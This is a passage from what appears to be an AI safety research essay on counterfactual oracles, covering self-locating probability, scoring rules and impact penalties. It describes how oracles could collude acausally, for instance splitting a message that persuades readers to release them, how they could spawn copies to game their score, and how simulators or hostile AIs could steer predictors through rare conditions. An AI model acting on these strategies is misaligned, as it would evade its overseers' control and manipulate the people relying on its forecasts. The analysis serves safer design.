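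Now suppose the engineers add a random digit, unrelated to the grid, to each instance's input. This reduces q to 1/10 and raises the forecaster's credence to 0.86. With two random digits, the credence is about 0.90. Adding irrelevant digits has moved the forecaster almost all the way from one rival answer to the other.

Neal doubts that Beauty could have exactly the same experience twice, and warns against thought experiments that assume she could. His caution is reasonable for people, but an engineer can give a program the same input as often as she likes. Carlsmith reports a related objection that in a universe large enough to contain every possible observer, someone has your evidence whichever theory is true, so under Neal's rule you could not learn from it. Neal avoids this problem by applying his rule only to universes small enough that two observers are unlikely to have the same memories.

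### Supposing that no instance ran

All three rules fail if the forecaster applies them directly to a world without instances. Suppose a random switch blocks every start signal on 1% of evenings, whatever the state of the grid, and an instance considers such an evening. Under SIA, the outage-prone world and the quiet world each get a weight of 0.5 × 0, so the credence is zero divided by zero. Under SSA, the reference class contains no instances, whether or not it includes a human. Under Neal's rule, the probability that someone has the instance's evidence is zero in both worlds.

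The prior has no such difficulty. The switch doesn't depend on the grid, so the outage-prone state has a probability of 0.5 on a blocked evening, as on any other.

A third procedure is to update first and then remove the instances. An instance that accepts SIA starts with its credence of 0.9, then imagines someone switching off every instance by hand. Switching them off doesn't alter the grid, so its credence stays at 0.9.

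| Principle | Credence while running | Rule applied directly to a world with no instances | Update first, then remove the instances |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIA | 0.90 | 0/0 | 0.90 |
| SSA, instances only | 0.50 | 0/0 | 0.50 |
| SSA, instances and 1 human | 0.64 | 0/0 | 0.64 |
| Neal's rule, identical inputs | 0.50 | 0/0 | 0.50 |
| Neal's rule, two random digits in each input | 0.90 | 0/0 | 0.90 |

The two figures measure different things in the utility's records. Over 1,000 evenings, the switch blocks 10, of which about 5 are outage-prone, so the probability that a blocked evening is outage-prone is 0.5. On the other 990 evenings, the engineers start about 4,950 instances of the program, and 4,455 of them run in the outage-prone state, which gives 0.9 as the fraction of runs in that state. A designer who defines the absence condition by a blocked signal is asking about blocked evenings, so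 0.9 is the wrong figure for that purpose.

To find out what the grid is like when no instance runs, the designer should therefore remove the instances from an outsider's description of the world before anyone applies a rule of self-location. No such rule is needed after that. The designer can still use ordinary evidence, as long as it is stated as facts about the district, the way an operator who is present every evening would know them. That includes "The meter has power" but not "I am one of the instances that are running."

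A defender of SIA could object that this throws away evidence. If a running forecaster is a sign of an outage-prone grid, then 0.9 is the better estimate for tonight, and would have been even if someone had unplugged the machines. The objection has some force, since the engineer at the substation would also say 0.9. But the operator in the control room would say 0.5 about the same grid on the same evening, and both are using their evidence correctly.

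If an impact penalty compared an instance's credence while it runs with the prior's 0.5 for a blocked evening, the result would depend on the choice between SIA and SSA. The apparent impact would be 0.4 under SIA and zero under SSA with only instances in the reference class.

### Whether the scoring rule settles the matter

Perhaps the forecaster's beliefs about its own location don't matter, because the designers can determine its report through its reward. Suppose each instance reports a probability p that the grid is outage-prone, and the designers penalize it by the squared error. The penalty is (1 − p)² if the grid is outage-prone and p² if it is quiet. Identical instances with identical inputs report the same p.

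Let a be the expected number of times the outage-prone penalty counts, and b the expected number of times the quiet penalty counts. The total expected penalty is a(1 − p)² + bp², which is lowest when the report p equals a/(a + b). The best report therefore depends on how the designers arrange the erasures and combine the scores, because those choices determine a and b.

If each instance has its own 1% chance of erasure and the designers add up the scores, a is 0.5 × 9 × 0.01 and b is 0.5 × 0.01, so the best report is 0.9. If a single erasure hides every report on 1% of evenings and the designers average the scores for each evening, an evening with nine instances counts the same as an evening with one, so the best report is 0.5.

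The designers could also combine the two methods by giving each instance a separate erasure and averaging whichever scores they get that evening. They get at least one score on 8.6% of outage-prone evenings but on only 1% of quiet ones, so the best report is 0.896. Averaging doesn't bring the best report back to 0.5, because rare erasures seldom leave more than one score to average. As erasures become more common, the best report falls to 0.86 at 10%, 0.67 at 50% and 0.5 when the designers hide everything. Neal's rule gives the same figures when q is 10%, 50% and 100%, since both calculations use the chance that something happens to at least one of nine instances. If the designers instead divide the total score by the number of instances running, and count unhidden reports as zero, the best report is 0.5 at any erasure rate.

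The same ambiguity arises in the Sleeping Beauty problem. *Minimizing Inaccuracy for Self-Locating Beliefs* (2005) measures the inaccuracy of Beauty's beliefs by their squared error. She should give heads a probability of 1/3 if she wants to minimise her total error over all her wakings, and 1/2 if she wants to minimise her average error. *Anthropic probabilities and cost functions* extends this to copies in general. Adding up the copies' errors leads to SIA and averaging them leads to SSA, so on this view neither principle gives a probability until someone has decided how to combine the errors.

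Even "averaging" is ambiguous if the experiment happens more than once. *Sleeping Beauty an accuracy based approach* compares several ways of combining Beauty's errors over repeated experiments. The choice also affects the forecaster's best report. If the designers average all the reports from one evening, the best report is 0.5. If they pool the reports from two evenings before averaging, it is 0.7, because when one evening is outage-prone and the other quiet, nine of the ten reports come from the outage-prone one. As they pool more evenings, the best report approaches 0.9.

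These are the best reports from the designers' point of view, before anything runs. An instance that works out its own report needs a credence, and also a view about whether its decision tells it anything about the other instances. Causal decision theory counts only what a choice causes, so the instance would treat its report as affecting its own score alone. Evidential decision theory also counts what a choice is evidence for, so the instance would treat all nine reports as changing together. If the designers add up the scores, the resulting reports are:

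| Principle | Own report considered alone | All reports considered together |
|---|---|---|
| SIA | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| SSA, instances only | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| SSA, instances and 1 human | 0.64 | 0.94 |

Only two of the six combinations reach the designers' 0.9. SIA with evidential reasoning counts the nine instances twice, once in the credence and once in the stakes. *Anthropics* makes the general point that SIA works with a causal kind of decision theory, and that SSA works with an evidential kind if its reference class is as narrow as possible. SSA with a wider class doesn't give the best advance policy with either kind of decision theory.

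The second pairing may not be safe in every case. *A Dutch book against sleeping beauties who are evidential decision theorists* (Conitzer, 2015) presents a variant of the Sleeping Beauty problem in which evidential reasoners who answer either 1/2 or 1/3 can be offered bets that each look acceptable but together guarantee a loss. The argument requires an agent's action to be evidence about what it would do in situations where its information is different but symmetrical. Instances that differ only in a random digit could easily meet this condition.

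### Bets and Armstrong's decision theory

Bets seem to offer a simpler test. Neal supposes that at every waking Beauty can take a bet that wins $2 after tails and loses $3 after heads. She refuses if her credence in heads is 1/2, since she expects to lose 50 cents, and accepts if it is 1/3. Over many runs of the experiment, accepting earns her an average of 50 cents per run, because she wins twice after tails and loses once after heads. She could work this out on Sunday and would want herself to accept.

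Armstrong replies that this argument assumes Beauty adds up the winnings of all her wakings. In his example, she can pay £x at each waking for a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. If she cares about the total, she gains £2(1 − x) after tails and loses £x after heads, so the coupon is worth up to 67p to her. If she cares about the average gain per waking, she gains only £(1 − x) after tails, so the coupon is worth up to 50p.

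A coupon that pays £1 if the grid is outage-prone would be worth 90p to instances of the forecaster that care about their total gain and 50p to instances that care about their average gain. If the average also includes one human who gains nothing, the coupon is worth 64p, the same figure SSA gives with one human in the reference class. Armstrong shows that, in general, choosing a reference class in SSA corresponds to choosing whose welfare to include in an average.

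Armstrong's anthropic decision theory doesn't use self-locating probabilities, only the probabilities that an outsider would give to each world. An agent looks for what he calls a self-confirming linking, which is a restriction on two agents' joint decisions that holds if both believe it. For identical instances, "We will both decide the same way" is such a linking, because if each believes it and acts on it, their decisions match. The agent accepts the linking with any agent that would also accept it, then chooses the action with the highest expected value.

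Under this theory, the presumptuous philosopher's odds depend on whose winnings he cares about. Suppose the larger universe contains a trillion trillion philosophers like him and the smaller universe contains just one. If he cares only about his own winnings, he bets at even odds. If he wants to maximise everyone's total winnings, he accepts odds of a trillion trillion to one in favour of the larger universe, because the bet would pay out a trillion trillion times there. Armstrong finds this no stranger than any other calculation with a small probability and an enormous payoff.

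Selfishness is the hardest motive to define. Suppose there are nine servers, and an instance runs on each of them in the outage-prone state but on only one, chosen at random, in the quiet state. If an instance on server 4 cared only about what server 4 gains, it would lose x on a ninth of quiet evenings, and the coupon would be worth 90p to it. If it regarded whichever instance ran on a quiet evening as itself, the coupon would be worth 50p. Armstrong calls the first kind of agent physically selfish and the second psychologically selfish, and doubts that selfishness is a stable idea.

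Adlam (2024), in *Against Self-Location*, goes further and argues that no assignment of purely self-locating credences is ever rationally compelling. In practical matters, she says, such credences simply encode the reasoner's goals. One objection is that someone who asks whether the grid is outage-prone seems to be asking about the grid, not about her own goals. But the engineer at the substation and the operator in the control room can get good answers to that question, 0.9 and 0.5, without any purely self-locating belief. The remaining dispute is about the credence of an instance that doesn't know which of them it is advising.

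Armstrong's theory suits the absence condition because it starts from the outsider's probabilities. An instance that follows it would use a probability of 0.5 for a blocked evening, without dividing by zero. The theory doesn't specify the instance's goals, though, and Armstrong presents it as a practical proposal without claiming it is the ideal way to decide.

### What the designer still has to choose

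The scoring rule therefore determines the forecaster's report only after the designers have made the choices that distinguish SIA from SSA. They must decide whether erasures are shared or separate, whether to add or average scores, and over what period to do so. If they leave any of this to the forecaster, its report will depend on whichever principle of self-location and decision theory it follows.

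The best way to choose between the two figures is by who will use the report. An operator who reads one report each evening needs 0.5, so her forecaster should have shared erasures and a score averaged for each evening. If each instance advises only the engineer at its own substation, that engineer needs 0.9, which separate erasures and added scores would reward. A utility that wants both figures should ask two separate questions.

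In the control room case, the utility could also remove the disagreement by running nine instances every evening and discarding eight reports. Both worlds then contain nine instances, so SIA, SSA and Neal's rule all give 0.5, provided each world also has the same number of humans in the reference class. The scoring schemes all reward 0.5 too. This requires eight extra runs on every quiet evening, and it fails if somebody else runs copies of the forecaster on the same input and the number of copies depends on the grid.

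## When people and other AIs react to the absence

If the forecaster were missing from the district, people there would notice. The calculations so far have assumed that the crews would then stay at the depot, but the operators might panic, restart the forecaster or ask somebody else. Another company's forecaster might also still be running. Any of these would change the world that the absence condition describes.

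### A rare failure that looks like a common one

Armstrong has two worries about a start signal that fails with only a tiny probability, ε. People who saw such an unlikely event might conclude that their whole picture of the world was wrong and start behaving wildly. Or they might be embarrassed by the failure and switch the AI on anyway.

Either reaction would undermine the impact penalty. Suppose the operators took a one-in-a-million failure for sabotage and shut down the grid to inspect it. The baseline would be a district without power, so the forecaster could cause a blackout with little or no penalty. Now suppose the operators restarted the forecaster 90% of the time. On the eve of a rough day, the crews would go out in 90% of the cases where the signal had failed, and the penalty for reporting 20% would fall from 0.90 to 0.09. If the operators always restarted the forecaster, the penalty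 would be zero whatever it did, because it would do the same thing after the restart.

Armstrong's remedy is to send the signal through two stages. The first, Y, lets it through 99% of the time, and the second, X, lets it through with probability 1 − ε. People can't tell which stage blocked the signal, but the AI bases its comparison on not-X. The signal fails at the first stage with probability 0.01 and at the second with probability 0.99ε. For someone who sees only that it has failed,

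P(not-Y | not-Y or not-X) = 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99ε) ≈ 1 − 100ε.

If ε is one in a million, the probability that a failure is the ordinary kind is 0.9999. The operators therefore treat every failure as the ordinary kind, which happens about once in 100 evenings, even on the rare evenings that define the AI's baseline. Ordinary failures are also common enough that the utility could plan for them by buying insurance or committing in advance not to try again the same evening. Armstrong adds that the arrangement has to fool only the people, not the AI, and that it is unsuitable if not-X is very dangerous.

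The first stage reintroduces the missed warnings that a one-in-a-million signal avoided, but it lets the utility observe how its operators behave without a forecaster on three or four evenings a year. An impact penalty could use the first stage as its condition, without the second, since people react to both in the same way. The second stage is useful only if the designers want to attach something to the rarer event that would be unacceptable once in 100 evenings.

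### Asking a second oracle

When an erasure hides an oracle's forecast, operators can ask another oracle. Armstrong and O'Rourke forbid this. If E1 and E2 are the erasures of two oracles' answers, the first oracle reports E(F | E1), its expectation of F given that its own answer stays hidden. The designers want E(F | E1, E2), the expectation when neither answer has any influence. These expectations can differ if people respond to E1 by reading the second oracle's answer.

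On the evening before a rough day, this difference reverses the forecast. Suppose that after an erasure the operators ask a second forecaster, which has its own 1% chance of erasure and no replacement. It reports a 40% risk, and if the operators read this, they send out the crews, which cuts the risk to 10%. The first forecaster predicts this and reports 0.99 × 10% + 0.01 × 40%, or 10.3%. On the 99% of evenings when the operators read that report, they keep the crews at the depot and face a 40% risk. With a third forecaster in reserve, the first would again report about 40%.

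A retry can also be harmless. If a student will pass an exam unless an oracle tells her she will fail, the last oracle in line predicts a pass, and so does every oracle before it. But people can only know whether a retry is safe if they know how they will respond to each possible answer.

They may also ask the same question twice without realizing it. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* predicts that operators will want answers to all their questions, and so will rephrase the ones that an erasure has blocked. Different questions can also have connected answers. If the utility hides the probability of a power failure but publishes the expected number of homes without power, its operators can estimate that probability. Armstrong and O'Rourke allow several questions to share one erasure. The oracle receives the sum of its scores if the erasure happens and nothing otherwise. This would solve the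 problem for questions the designers recognized as related.

### Two oracles and one outcome

Another oracle can interfere even if nobody asks more than once. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* describes a hypothetical case in which OpenAI and DeepMind each ask their own counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle's prediction assumes that nobody will see its own answer but that people will see the other oracle's.

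In *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, Wei Dai (2019) points out that an erasure amounts to picking an episode at random for training. Unless the two companies coordinate, they pick episodes independently, so each oracle learns almost entirely from occasions when people could read the other's forecast.

The earlier simulation of company profits shows what follows. Company 20 makes 6 if nobody publishes a forecast, and otherwise makes 4.2 plus 60% of the published forecast. Suppose there are two oracles, A and B, and that people who see both forecasts act on the average. If an erasure hides A's forecast a, people see only B's forecast b, and the reverse holds for B. The two oracles therefore report

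a = 4.2 + 0.6b and b = 4.2 + 0.6a.

The only solution is for both oracles to report 10.5. Either oracle alone would report 6. Together they publish the self-confirming forecast that the design was supposed to rule out, even though neither gains anything by influencing the company.

This assumes that people always see the other forecast. More generally, let r be the probability that they read another oracle's forecast when they can't read this one. If both oracles reason in the same way, their common forecast x satisfies

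x = r(4.2 + 0.6x) + (1 − r) × 6, so x = (6 − 1.8r) / (1 − 0.6r).

| Chance that people read another oracle's forecast (r) | Forecast |
|---|---|
| 0% | 6.00 |
| 10% | 6.19 |
| 50% | 7.29 |
| 90% | 9.52 |
| 99% | 10.39 |
| 100% | 10.50 |

Two oracles with separate 1% erasures are in the row for 99%.

The consequences are worse on the hot, calm evening when a published forecast of 99% causes a blackout. If a rival forecaster publishes 99%, households charge their batteries whether or not they see the utility's own report, so the utility's forecaster also reports 99%. It would likewise match a rival forecast of 5%, and both pairs of forecasts are stable. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) finds something similar for a single forecaster that treats the outcome as fixed while choosing its forecast. Such a forecaster arrives at a self-confirming forecast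 but has no preference among them. The pair is therefore less dangerous than an ordinary oracle, which would choose the blackout for its better score. However, a counterfactual oracle on its own would never have reported 99%.

*Underspecification of Oracle AI* states that only self-confirming predictions are stable for such a pair. This is true of company 20 but not of a rough day. Suppose the operators send out the crews if either of two forecasts is 20% or more. One forecaster can report 10% while the other reports 40%. If an erasure hides the 10% forecast, the operators see only the 40%, send out the crews and face a risk of 10%. If an erasure hides the 40% forecast, they see only the 10%, keep the crews in and face a risk of 40%. Each forecaster is right about the world without its own report, even though the two forecasts differ. The weather doesn't determine which forecaster gives which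 figure.

Larger groups of predictors may never settle on stable predictions. *Multi-agent Performative Prediction* (Piliouras and Yu, 2022) studies agents that repeatedly adjust their predictions of an outcome that those predictions influence. In its model, each prediction pushes the outcome the opposite way, as a storm warning does. The model normally has one stable set of predictions, which the agents reach if they adjust slowly enough relative to their influence. But at any fixed speed of adjustment, enough combined influence can make the process chaotic, so that tiny differences in the agents' starting predictions lead to very different later ones. *When Predictions Shape Reality* mentions similar instability among financial institutions that predict the same market. These models don't include erasures, but oracles that learn while others publish are in much the same feedback loop.

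### A chain of replacements

The calculation changes if each oracle supposes that it doesn't exist, instead of supposing that nobody reads its answer. In a world without A, B is the only oracle. B then imagines a world with neither oracle, where the profit is 6, and publishes that figure. A therefore predicts 7.8. With three oracles, each has to imagine removing one more, and each predicts 8.88. With ten, each predicts 10.45. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* describes this as a search through n rounds of prediction for n oracles, which stops early if it reaches a self-confirming answer.

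The search can happen even if there is only one oracle. When people ask it an important question, this is strong evidence that they want an oracle's answer. If it supposes that it doesn't exist, it predicts that they will build another oracle and ask that one. The replacement would suppose that it didn't exist too, and predict its own replacement. According to *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, answers pass back along this chain until one confirms itself, and the original oracle gives that answer.

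The size of this effect depends on whether anyone has time to build the replacement. The table above applies again, with r as the chance that somebody builds one and publishes its forecast before the outcome. For tomorrow's power failure, r is close to zero. For a company's profit in five years, r might be 90%. The oracle would then forecast 9.52, although the profit without any oracle would be 6.

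### Which AI is absent

Suppose the control room runs two instances of the forecaster in case one crashes, and also subscribes to a rival company's program. Before a rough day, all three issue a warning, and any one warning is enough for the operators to send out the crews.

| What the designers remove | Who still warns the operators | Chance of a failure | Penalty for the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
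| One instance | The other instance and the rival | 10% | 0 |
| Both instances | The rival | 10% | 0 |
| Both instances and the rival | Nobody | 40% | 0.90 |

A utility deciding whether to pay for the second instance needs the first row, and one considering dropping the forecaster altogether needs the second. The third row shows what all this forecasting is worth.

Measuring an AI's impact by removing only one instance is dangerous as a safety rule. Suppose two instances both send the command that opens a circuit breaker. If the designers removed either one, the other would still open it, so each has zero impact by its own comparison, even though together they caused a blackout. Alice and Bob, the two AIs aiming a laser, avoided the penalty in the opposite way, by each assuming the other was off.

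Removing every instance is easy enough if a single signal starts them all, but harder if other people have copies. "Every similar program" also has no clear boundary. Last month's version of the forecaster might give the same warning, and so might a smaller program trained on its reports or a competitor trained on the same weather records.

How many reports are missing from the imagined world also depends on what the oracle counts as itself. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* distinguishes a causal oracle, which considers only the effects of its own instance's answer, from an acausal one, which also considers what that answer implies about the answers of copies and similar programs. A causal oracle that supposes it gives no answer imagines a world without one report, while an acausal oracle that supposes the same about its program imagines a world without any copy's report.

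An oracle might try to change how many copies of it there are. A reader of Wei Dai's post describes one that cares only about its score in the present episode, but arranges for people to run many "luckier" copies of it. Suppose the oracle expects an average penalty of 0.24, and can cause 99 more copies to run, each with the correct answer stored where it will find it. If it considers itself equally likely to be any of the 100 instances, it is 99% confident of being one of the lucky ones and expects a penalty of only 0.0024. Christiano replied that training would penalize this behaviour if it appeared there. The remaining danger is that training produces a system with a different goal from the one its designers rewarded.

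### Coordinating without communicating

In the examples of company profits and power failures, no oracle tried to help another. Armstrong and O'Rourke also consider oracles that help each other, in a different design that allows only very short answers. Suppose the designers trust any message of up to five bits, which can distinguish 32 answers, but their question has 1,024 possible answers. They could ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five. This is safe if they can check and reward the first half before they ask for the second. If they can score only the complete answer, each oracle can supply half of a dangerous message that persuades its readers to release both oracles.

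A counterfactual oracle gets no reward when people read its message, but it could still gain from the effects of another oracle's message. Suppose two utilities, North and South, each have a forecaster that writes a page of advice along with its percentage on the eve of a rough day in both districts. Each page has a separate 1% chance of erasure. If each page could persuade its readers to cut the power in the other district, both forecasters report 100%.

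When an erasure hides North's page, people still read South's page 99% of the time, and the power in North then fails as forecast. North's forecaster risks being wrong only if both pages stay hidden, in which case its average penalty is 0.60. Its average penalty across all erasures is therefore 0.006, compared with 0.24 for an honest forecast of 40%. South's forecaster gains just as much.

The persuasive text on North's own page never improves North's score, because the forecast is scored only if nobody reads that page. A forecaster that considered only the effects of its own page would have no reason to include the text. But if both utilities run the same program and it reasons acausally, North's forecaster can conclude, without communicating with South's, that South's will make the same choice and that both will score better if both include the text.

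Making your own forecaster causal does not fully protect you if somebody else built the other forecaster. Suppose South's page leads its readers to build an AI that gains access to North's hidden report and cuts North's power only if the report includes the favour to South. Including the favour would then directly raise the score of North's forecaster, so even a causal forecaster would include it.

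People often coordinate without communicating. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) traces the study of this to the economist Thomas Schelling, who argued that people often do it by choosing whichever option stands out, known as a focal point. Language models can do this too, and *More than Independent* (2026) cites evidence that a model is much more likely to match its own copy's answer than one person is to match another's. Still, choosing the same word is much simpler than planning a joint sabotage, so this is only weak evidence that oracles would manage the bargain between North and South. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* expresses hope that training will produce causal oracles by default, but notes that a clever acausal oracle would behave identically on the training data.

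Designers could also remove the oracles' incentive to bargain with each other by making them compete. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) studies predictors that compete for accuracy in a zero-sum game, where one predictor's gain is always another's loss. It proves that such predictors have no incentive to influence which action a decision maker takes. Two predictors rewarded this way couldn't both profit from a bargain unless it gave them control of the scoring system.

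### Removing all the oracles at once

*Underspecification of Oracle AI* concludes that the only way to stop oracles from reaching self-confirming answers together is to suppose a world where oracles do not and cannot exist, and that nobody knows how to train for this. This conclusion is too strong if one organisation controls all the oracles involved, because it can hide all their answers with a single random draw. The two oracles asked about company 20 would then both report 6. North and South would both go back to reporting 40%, since neither page could help the other's forecaster when the forecasts were scored.

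The shared draw has to cover every oracle whose published answer could affect the outcome, so rival companies would have to agree on it. Short-range questions make this easier, because fewer other answers appear before the outcome. A shared draw also concentrates the harm from erasures, because every utility in the country loses its forecast before the same storm. If the draws were separate, utilities would lose their forecasts on different evenings and could lend each other crews.

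If the companies can't agree, each oracle could instead suppose that every oracle, including itself, gives a null answer, one with no information. An oracle can do this even if the others don't, as long as it can recognise them in its model of the world. But if the supposition also covers the future, the oracle may predict that people stop building oracles because they never get any information from them. If it covers only the present question, the oracle may predict how people behave when all the oracles give null answers at once, which would bring back Armstrong's first worry.

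The null answer can also apply to a program instead of a machine. Supposing that a program gives an answer it doesn't give is a logical counterfactual, like supposing that the millionth digit of pi is 7 when it isn't. An oracle would search its model of the world for every computation that works as it does and blank out the result. This would cover copies the designers didn't know about, but nobody has a precise rule for deciding when two computations are the same.

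Armstrong has proposed a decision rule that uses this supposition to prevent bargains. The oracle first assumes that it and anything that reasons like it will give a fixed default answer, then works out how other oracles would respond. It holds those responses fixed and chooses its own best answer. Under this rule, North's forecaster would assume that its page contained no favour, conclude that South had no reason to offer one, and report 40%.

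The rule works less well for company 20. If oracle A assumes that it publishes nothing, it expects B to report 6, and so reports 7.8. If B can work this out, it reports 8.88, and A is wrong about B. Armstrong accepts such mistakes as a consequence of refusing all deals. An opponent could also exploit the rule by committing in advance to a harmful message, because A would treat that message as fixed and choose its best response.

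The earlier proposal of a world where nobody can read any oracle's answer would also end the chain of replacements if the ban were impossible to break, because a second oracle would be as useless as the first. But if the ban also covered the computer models behind ordinary weather forecasts, the forecaster would have to describe a country where nobody gets advance warning of storms.

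## Simulations and the manipulation of rare conditions

Anyone who controls the rare occasions when a counterfactual oracle's answer stays hidden can also steer its published forecasts. The utility can secure its erasure device and automatic scorer, but someone can run a copy of the forecaster elsewhere, on the same input, without access to either. If the forecaster can't tell whether it is the original or the copy, it has to account for what happens to the copy. For the forecaster, the simulation hypothesis is that its input comes from a simulation someone else runs.

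### A threat against a duplicate

Philosophers discussed this kind of leverage before anyone applied it to oracles. In *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*, Elga imagines a villain in an impregnable battlestation on the moon who is about to destroy the Earth. The Philosophy Defense Force, which never lies, sends him a message telling him that it has built a replica of the battlestation and put a duplicate of Dr. Evil inside, who has exactly the same experiences and is reading the same message. The Force will treat the duplicate well if he surrenders within ten minutes and torture him otherwise.

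Elga argues that Dr. Evil should now think it equally likely that he is the duplicate or the original, and so should surrender. Elga uses the same principle that made Beauty's two wakings after tails equally likely, but applies it to two people instead of two days.

The argument for an even split uses a coin with a 10% chance of heads. Researchers toss it while a man named Al sleeps, and duplicate him however it lands. When Al wakes, he should assign heads a probability of 10%, even if he then learns that he is Al. Elga's third claim is that Al should also assign heads 10% if he learns "either it landed heads and I am Al, or it landed tails and I am the duplicate". To support this, Elga describes a version in which the coin decides who wakes, Al after heads and the duplicate after tails. Whoever wakes has learned nothing about how the coin landed, so the probability of heads should stay at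 10%.

Heads-and-Al has a tenth of the combined probability when paired with either tails-and-Al or tails-and-duplicate, so the two tails cases are equally likely. Tails has a probability of 90%, so each gets 45%. Heads-and-Al must then get 5%, which leaves 5% for heads-and-duplicate. The two Al cases add up to 50%, so Al is 50% confident that he is Al.

Someone who rejects the principle can deny the third claim. If Al may trust his memories of being Al, he can conclude on waking that the coin landed heads. Elga thinks that knowing about the duplicate undermines those memories, since the duplicate has them too. Weatherson, in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, objects that indifference principles usually confuse uncertainty with risk. A coin has known chances, but Al's ignorance of who he is doesn't give him a 50% chance of being Al. This weakens the case for a credence of exactly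 one half. But Dr. Evil may have reason to surrender even if his credence that he is the duplicate is only 10%, if the torture is bad enough.

Two features of the story limit what it shows about predictors. Dr. Evil knows that the duplicate exists, and Elga's principle doesn't require anyone to take a merely possible duplicate seriously. He also cares about his own safety. If he cared only about blowing up the Earth, he could ignore the threat, because only the original's controls are connected to a bomb.

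### How rarity multiplies a small suspicion

An oracle receives no truthful message about its duplicates, so it may give the simulation hypothesis only a small probability. A rare condition can make that probability large. Let s be the predictor's probability, before it considers the condition, that it is in a simulation run by people who want to influence it. Let e be the probability of the rare event in reality, and assume for now that the simulators always produce it. The probability that the predictor is in a simulation and the event happens is s. The probability that it is in reality and the event happens is (1 − s)e. Therefore

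P(simulated given the event) = s / (s + (1 − s)e).

| Chance of the event in reality (e) | Result if s = 0.0001 | Result if s = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 0.1% | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| 0.001% | 0.91 | 0.99 |

The simulators gain control once s is about as large as e. Suppose they want the power to fail in the district, so before every rough day they hide the simulated forecaster's report and then show its scorer a night without a failure. The forecaster's report mixes their 0% with the real 40%. With s at 0.001, the forecaster reports about 36% if the utility hides 1% of its reports, and the operators still send out the crews. If the utility hides only 0.1%, the forecast falls to just under 20% and the crews stay at the depot, even though nobody has touched anything in the district.

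Hubinger and colleagues find the same limit for models that write text. Suppose users ask such a model to continue a document from next year that contains a full solution to the problem of making AI safe. Because people are unlikely to find one that soon, the model might treat a deceptive AI that wrote the "solution" to manipulate its readers as the most likely author, and then imitate that AI as well as it can. If a hostile AI may already exist and can fake any observation, no condition about the future can reduce the probability of its involvement below the probability that it exists now. So users can't safely ask about anything less likely than that, as judged by the model's probabilities. Users may consider a nuclear war a fairly likely premise, while the model, having learned enough about international politics, assigns it a very low probability.

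A predictor that writes text can also fail more abruptly than one that reports a percentage. With e at 0.001 and s at 0.0001, simulators lower a numerical forecast only from 40% to 36%. A model that picks one explanation of its evidence and continues the text from it would write what the simulators want about once in eleven answers. Hubinger and colleagues add that feeding an answer back in as the start of the next question makes the problem worse, because a year of research that appears overnight is even less likely than one that takes a year. If two conditions in a row each have a real chance of 0.001, their joint chance is one in a million, and the simulators' share rises from 0.09 to 0.99.

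### Where copies have to be counted

The formula is ordinary conditional probability, and it applies to any hidden manipulator. For example, s could be the chance that a saboteur has taken over the erasure device. There is only one forecaster in that case, so there is no uncertainty about which forecaster it is. The same is true when the manipulator is the hostile AI that may already exist.

How much simulators can raise s by running more copies depends on whether the forecaster follows SIA or SSA. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that someone runs a thousand copies of the forecaster alongside the real one, and that otherwise nobody runs any. Under SIA, which counts the copies, s is about 0.001. Under SSA with the narrowest reference class, the copies don't make their own world any more likely, so s stays just under one in a million. If the utility hides 0.1% of its reports, the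 simulators' share after an erasure is 0.50 under SIA and 0.001 under SSA. Anyone with enough computers can therefore manipulate a forecaster that follows SIA, while only simulators whose existence is already fairly likely can manipulate one that follows this version of SSA.

If the forecaster is certain that the thousand copies exist, both principles, like Elga's, make it 99.9% confident that it is one of them.

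Adding random digits to the input wouldn't protect a forecaster that counts copies in this way. If each copy gets a random digit, only a tenth of the copies match any particular input, but the real forecaster also had only a one-in-ten chance of receiving that input, so the ratio stays the same.

A start signal that fails at random is harder for simulators to exploit. A simulator who always blocks the signal never runs the AI, so there are no copies to count. Sabotage is still a problem. Suppose the gas blocks the signal once in a million evenings, and a saboteur blocks it once in 100,000. Given a blocked signal, the probability of sabotage is 0.91. An AI that calculates its impact penalty by conditioning on "the signal failed" would then compare the real world mostly with worlds in which criminals have broken into the utility.

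### Whether simulators would always produce the event

The formula's least secure assumption is that simulators always produce the event. If they do so with probability a, the result is

sa / (sa + (1 − s)e).

With s and e both at 0.001, halving a lowers the simulators' share from 0.50 to 0.33. If a equals e, the event is as rare in simulations as in reality, so the share is s. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a less reliable manipulator lowers the limit on safe conditions accordingly.

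Simulators who want to influence a counterfactual oracle have a good reason to make a equal to 1, because published answers earn no reward and a simulated run with a published answer would not help them. But people might run simulations for other reasons. A historian who wanted to know how a utility behaved would let the erasure device work normally, and so would not add to the distortion. Only simulators with a motive to deceive this particular oracle should be counted in s. That should make s very small for a forecast about one district, since few beings able to simulate the district would care where its repair crews spend the night. This argument is less reassuring for an oracle that advises on a war or on the design of a new AI.

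A truly random device also prevents anyone inside the real world from manipulating the rare condition. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that people commit in advance to ignoring the predictor's output if a quantum random number generator produces a certain number. Everyone ignoring a powerful predictor would otherwise be so odd that the predictor might treat this as evidence that a hostile AI had already taken over. The commitment provides another explanation, the random number, which no hostile AI can choose. The predictor must still treat the device as random, and its users can give it only observations, which someone could have faked. The device does not stop a simulator, who decides what every instrument in the simulation shows.

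Any people in the simulation might also realize that they are in one, because an event that is very rare in reality but certain in a simulation is strong evidence of it. They may then start to behave strangely. The simulators can avoid this by leaving people out.

### An oracle whose users may not exist

Leaving out the people is central to David Matolcsi's version of the argument in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case*. In his example, humanity must choose between going to war with a neighbouring alien civilisation and giving in to its territorial demands. Humanity asks an honest, superintelligent oracle whether, under each option, humanity's president will look back on the choice with approval in ten years. By any normal calculation, humanity would win the war and the demands are unjust.

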